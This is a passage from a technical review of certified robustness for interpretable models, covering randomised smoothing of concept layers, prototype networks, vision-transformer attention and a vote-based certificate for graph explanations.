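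If the label head f is linear, feeding it the averaged concepts gives the same class scores as running the whole network on every noisy copy and averaging the results. A nonlinear head can behave unpredictably on averaged concepts. For example, if the network detects a black wing in half the copies and a grey one in the other half, the head receives 0.5 for both, a combination that may never occur in its training data. Training f on averaged scores would help, but would require many noisy copies of each training image.

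Sampling is cheaper than it is for saliency maps. Each copy needs only a forward pass through g, with no gradients, and there are far fewer scores to bound. For 112 concepts, 95 per cent confidence and a sampled score of 0.9, the Hoeffding margin used by Levine and colleagues gives these radii:

| Noisy copies | Margin for sampling error | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.205 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.19 |
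| 8,192 | 0.023 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.26 |

The radius is still small. On a 224 by 224 colour image, an attack that changes every pixel value by 8 levels has an L2 norm nearly 50 times the radius of 0.26.

For a small network, a developer could avoid smoothing and leave the predictor unchanged. The layer-by-layer bounds that Gu and colleagues use apply to any unit, including one that outputs a concept score. If the score's lower bound is above the threshold, the concept cannot disappear.

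In the networks that class activation mapping was designed for, the score of a class is the average of the cells in its map, plus a constant. The map is therefore a step in computing the label, so the method can be considered a built-in explanation, although most papers call it post-hoc. In that sense, Gu and colleagues have already certified a built-in explanation, but only for very small networks and tiny perturbations.

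### Interpretable networks with certified labels

A certificate for a network with built-in explanations does not necessarily cover the explanation. Zhang and colleagues smoothed bottleneck models and a prototype network called PixPNet by adding Gaussian noise to the input code of their image generator and by randomly flipping the generator's concepts. The Gaussian noise gives a radius within which the label cannot change, and the random flipping gives a number of concept flips that cannot change the label.

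The second guarantee is that the label will stay the same if someone changes the concepts in the picture. To defend against concept attacks, Sinha and colleagues want almost the reverse, which is for the predicted concepts to stay the same when someone changes the pixels. Both guarantees also apply only to images the generator can produce.

The bottleneck also did not make the labels easier to certify. On generated birds, the standard network generally had higher accuracy and larger radii than the bottleneck model under Gaussian noise, especially heavy noise. Under concept flips, the bottleneck's radius was similar or smaller. On the ten-class object dataset, both models were 100 per cent accurate at every level of Gaussian noise, with nearly identical radii. The test cannot distinguish between two very stable models, because with 1,000 noisy copies and ten classes, the radius cannot exceed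 about 2.5σ even if every copy gets the same label.

Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, build the guarantee into the model and need no noise. Their network compares an image with a set of stored components. In the basic version, it detects component k with probability

exp(−d/sₖ),

where d is the distance from the image to the component and sₖ is a learned scale. Each class then has weights for the components that should be present and for those that should be absent. A perturbation of length ρ can change any distance by at most ρ, so it can change a detection probability by at most a factor of e^(ρ/sₖ). From this they derive a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change the label, and they train the network to increase it.

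On MNIST, the version trained this way was 87.8 per cent accurate on clean images and 62.8 per cent accurate under attacks of length 1. It was both correct and certified at that length for only 15.2 per cent of images. An older prototype method, GLVQ, had a higher certified accuracy (32.3 per cent) but was less accurate on clean images (80.5 per cent). Saralajew and colleagues attribute the gap to repeated use of the triangle inequality, which loosens their bound at every step.

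Their theorem covers the label, but the first step of its proof also bounds the explanation. A perturbation of length ρ can lower a component's detection probability by at most a factor of e^(ρ/sₖ), so a component detected with probability 0.9 stays above 0.5 for any perturbation shorter than sₖ ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59sₖ. This is again a derivation, and it holds only when the components are stored as whole images. If a deep network first converts the image into features, the bound applies to changes in the features, and a tiny change to the pixels may change the features a lot, which is the weakness that the attacks on ProtoPNet exploit.

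### Smoothing attention in vision transformers

In *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) make a claim similar to that of Sinha and colleagues. They regard attention as a built-in explanation and write that earlier methods for stabilising post-hoc explanations cannot be directly applied to it. They then apply randomised smoothing, with an extra step that addresses some of the drawbacks above. After adding Gaussian noise to the image, they remove most of it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. The transformer receives a nearly normal image, so it does not need retraining. The proof still holds because it allows any processing after the noise is added.

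Under their definition, a transformer is faithful if, for every perturbation within a radius R, at least a share β of the top k patches stays in the top k and the distribution of predicted labels hardly changes. The proof follows the Rényi-divergence argument of Liu and colleagues. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the required noise variance is larger by a factor equal to the number of input values, which is the usual loss in high dimensions.

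To test the radius, Hu, Liu and colleagues searched for perturbations that changed the label. They succeeded 23 per cent of the time at 1.5R and 64 per cent at 2R, which suggests the bound on the label is fairly tight. The test does not measure how tight the bound on the attention is.

In *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025) repeated the original paper's main experiments, scoring each map by how well it picked out the object in an attacked image. On a standard transformer, smoothing and denoising raised the pixel accuracy of the best of the original attention methods from 0.73 to 0.77, close to the original paper's rise from 0.73 to 0.76. But on another transformer, DeiT, smoothing and denoising lowered the accuracy of raw attention weights from 0.66 to 0.60.

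Kurek and colleagues could not verify either of the two theorems they examined. They found a counterexample to the first, which gives the condition for the label to be safe, but their repair only changes "at most" to "less than". They could not follow the proof of the second, which sets the amount of noise needed, and substituted the bound of Liu and colleagues. Presumably because of a misprint, their version sets a maximum amount of noise instead of a minimum, so a network with no noise would qualify.

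The original formula for top-k stability may be correct despite its flawed proof. Measuring the divergence between the two attention maps in the opposite order gives the same formula, and Gaussian noise limits the divergence equally in both orders. For a map with scores 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with k = 2 and α = 2, the original formula allows a divergence of 0.0197 and the replacement allows 0.0202. The original formula does require positive scores that add up to 1.

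Computation is a bigger practical problem. Hu, Liu and colleagues call the method fast because denoising one copy takes about 0.32 seconds, but they also suggest repeating this 100,000 times, which would take about nine hours per image if copies were processed one at a time. Kurek and colleagues followed the original demonstration code and used two copies per image, and the running time still rose more than tenfold in some cases. Two copies are far too few for a certificate, so the improvements they measured are empirical.

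### Smoothing a concept layer

Hu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis*, apply the same procedure to a layer of named medical concepts. Their method is the closest of these to a smoothed concept bottleneck model. They tested it on skin lesions, chest scans, blood cells and retinal scans, using noise with a standard deviation of 8 grey levels. The table shows how far an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels moved the concept scores, as a fraction of the length of the original score vector.

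| Images | No defence | Noise only | Denoiser only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Chest scans | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Blood cells | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Retinal scans | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The combination made the concepts more stable on all four datasets, though the gain on retinal scans was slight. Most of the benefit came from the denoiser. Noise alone helped little and lowered accuracy on clean images by between 0.2 and 0.9 percentage points, but adding the denoiser recovered the loss. This loss in accuracy was small, but the noise was also less than a sixth as strong as σ = 0.2. With noise this weak, a concept with an average score of 0.9 would have a threshold radius of only 0.04.

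These results provide little evidence about certified robustness, because the attack perturbations are far larger than any radius that smoothing could certify with so little noise. The attacks also lowered the models' accuracy, so they were not label-preserving like those Sinha and colleagues designed.

Hu, Lai and colleagues' theorem for concepts has the same form as the one for attention. But their concept scores come from a linear projection, so they can be negative and need not add up to 1. Without rescaling, the theorem does not apply to them. Even with rescaling, it would protect the ranking of the concepts but not the judgement of whether each one is present.

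To keep accuracy high, their network also passes the transformer's ordinary image features to the final layer alongside the concepts, so it is not a true bottleneck. The label can depend on information that the concepts do not show, so a guarantee for the concepts would cover only part of the reasoning.

### Certifying the label and the explanation together

Voting can protect both a label and its explanation. In *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) study networks that classify graphs, such as molecules. An explanation is a small set of important edges, and an attacker can add or delete a limited number of edges in the graph.

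Their method, XGNNCert, assigns every possible edge to one of T groups. It builds T smaller graphs, each containing the real edges from one group and padding from several others. The padding includes every possible edge in those groups, whether or not the edge exists, so an attacker cannot alter it. Changing M edges therefore changes at most M of the smaller graphs. The network classifies all of them, and the most common label becomes the prediction. An explainer then marks the important edges in each graph that received that label, and the edges marked most often form the explanation.

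If 40 small graphs vote for one label and 30 for another, an attacker who changes four edges can at worst make the vote 36 to 34, so the label stays the same. A similar count of votes limits how many explanatory edges the attacker can displace. The guarantee holds with certainty because it involves no random sampling. On one dataset, at least two of the five correct edges were guaranteed to remain in the explanation when an attacker changed an average of 6.2 edges.

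Li and colleagues insist on certifying both the predicted label and its explanation, since a stable explanation of a wrong label is useless. Their explainer is a separate post-hoc method, despite the word "explainable" in the title. But the counting argument does not depend on what the votes are about, so the votes from the small graphs could also be used to decide whether a concept is present.

### How much of the claim survives

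Sinha and colleagues are right that ROPE and saliency-based training would not defend a bottleneck model's concepts. They are also right about Sparsified SmoothGrad if "directly" means attaching it to a trained network without changing the predictor. But the reason they give does not rule the method out, because its underlying lemma applies unchanged to concept probabilities. The resulting guarantee fits erasure and introduction attacks better than one based on top-K overlap would. Its practical value depends on how many concepts keep scores far from the threshold under noise, which can be determined only by an experiment on a retrained concept model.
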